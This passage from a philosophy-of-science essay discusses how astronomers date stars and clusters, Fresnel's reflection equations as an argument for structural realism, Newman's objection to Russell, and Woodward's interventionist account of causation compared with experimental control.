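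The same difficulty limits what Anderl calls the "cosmic laboratory", the universe's huge variety of objects and conditions. Astronomers can compare young stars with old ones instead of waiting billions of years for one star to age. But as Yao notes, they usually infer a star's age from a theory of how stars age, so the comparison partly relies on the theory it is meant to test.

Star clusters partly solve this problem, because all the stars in a cluster formed at about the same time. A star of *m* solar masses burns hydrogen in its core for roughly 10 billion / *m*^2.5 years, so one of two solar masses does so for about 1.8 billion years. If the stars above two solar masses have left this stage and the lighter ones have not, the cluster is about 1.8 billion years old. This calculation also relies on a theory of stars, but the theory must now fit stars of many different masses with a single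 age. Yao calls such fortunate cases "Rosetta Stones". Astronomers can also compare two independent estimates of age. When they estimated the ages of some white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, from both their light and their motions through the galaxy, they found a group that was much older than its light suggested.

### Knowledge of structure only

In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. He assumed that light is a vibration in an elastic substance, the ether, that fills all space. For light that strikes glass head-on, the reflected share is

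((*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1))²

where *n* is the refractive index of the glass. With *n* = 1.5 this gives 4%. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they still use Fresnel's equations, which also follow from the theory of electromagnetic fields. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall took this as evidence for structural realism, the view that science discovers how things are related but not what they are. Hacking had trusted in the electron while theories about it changed. Worrall trusted the equations while physicists changed their minds about what the equations describe.

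Structural realism seems to suit someone who has only data. The people who decoded the file on LessWrong found the exact rule behind its numbers without knowing whether the numbers measured anything. Russell defended a strong version of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that people know the physical world only through its effects on their senses, and can therefore infer its structure but nothing else about it.

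The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would be almost empty. Someone might claim to know that the world contains three things, and that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but between no others. Any three things, such as a teapot, the Moon and Napoleon, have such a relation, because in mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and the pairs (teapot, Moon) and (Moon, Napoleon) form a set with exactly this structure. The same construction works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. Unless the claim specifies the relation, we learn from it only how many things there are. Russell wrote to Newman that he "had not really intended to say" that people know nothing but structure.

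Structural realists can reply that they mean real physical relations, such as attraction, not arbitrary lists of pairs. But then they claim to know that a relation is of the right kind, which is more than knowing its structure. They can instead require the structure to fit what people observe. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that, under this requirement, a theory that describes unobservable things only by their structure amounts to little more than the claim that its observable predictions are correct.

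Newman's objection does not apply to a causal graph, because an arrow stands for a specific relation in which one variable would change if someone intervened on the other. An algorithm can draw the arrow from unlabelled columns of numbers, but the arrow's meaning comes from the idea of an intervention.

### Where the parties disagree

Some of these disputes are partly about what "intervention" means. Mikhalevich uses the word for something an investigator deliberately does to the system under study, while Woodward uses it for any change with the right causal features. Snow did not intervene on London's water, but the company that moved its intake upstream did something close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. Nobody has intervened on the Moon to study the tides in either sense, but Woodward requires only that we can work out from theory what an intervention would do. So causal knowledge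 does not require an investigator to intervene. For Woodward, causal statements are about what would happen under interventions that need only be conceivable, so astronomers can have causal knowledge of things they cannot manipulate.

Hacking was asking a different question, about which unseen things people should believe in. Someone can reject his answer about black holes and still think that experiments usually provide better evidence about causes.

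Both sides value control, but Currie and Levy disagree with Boyd and Matthiessen about whether researchers can generally expect more of it when they physically manipulate what they study. The answer depends on how often observers can find equally good data, which philosophers cannot settle by argument alone. Boyd and Matthiessen accept that random assignment helps most where researchers know least about possible confounders. Facebook's advertising is one such case, where even 5,000 facts about each user did not remove the bias.
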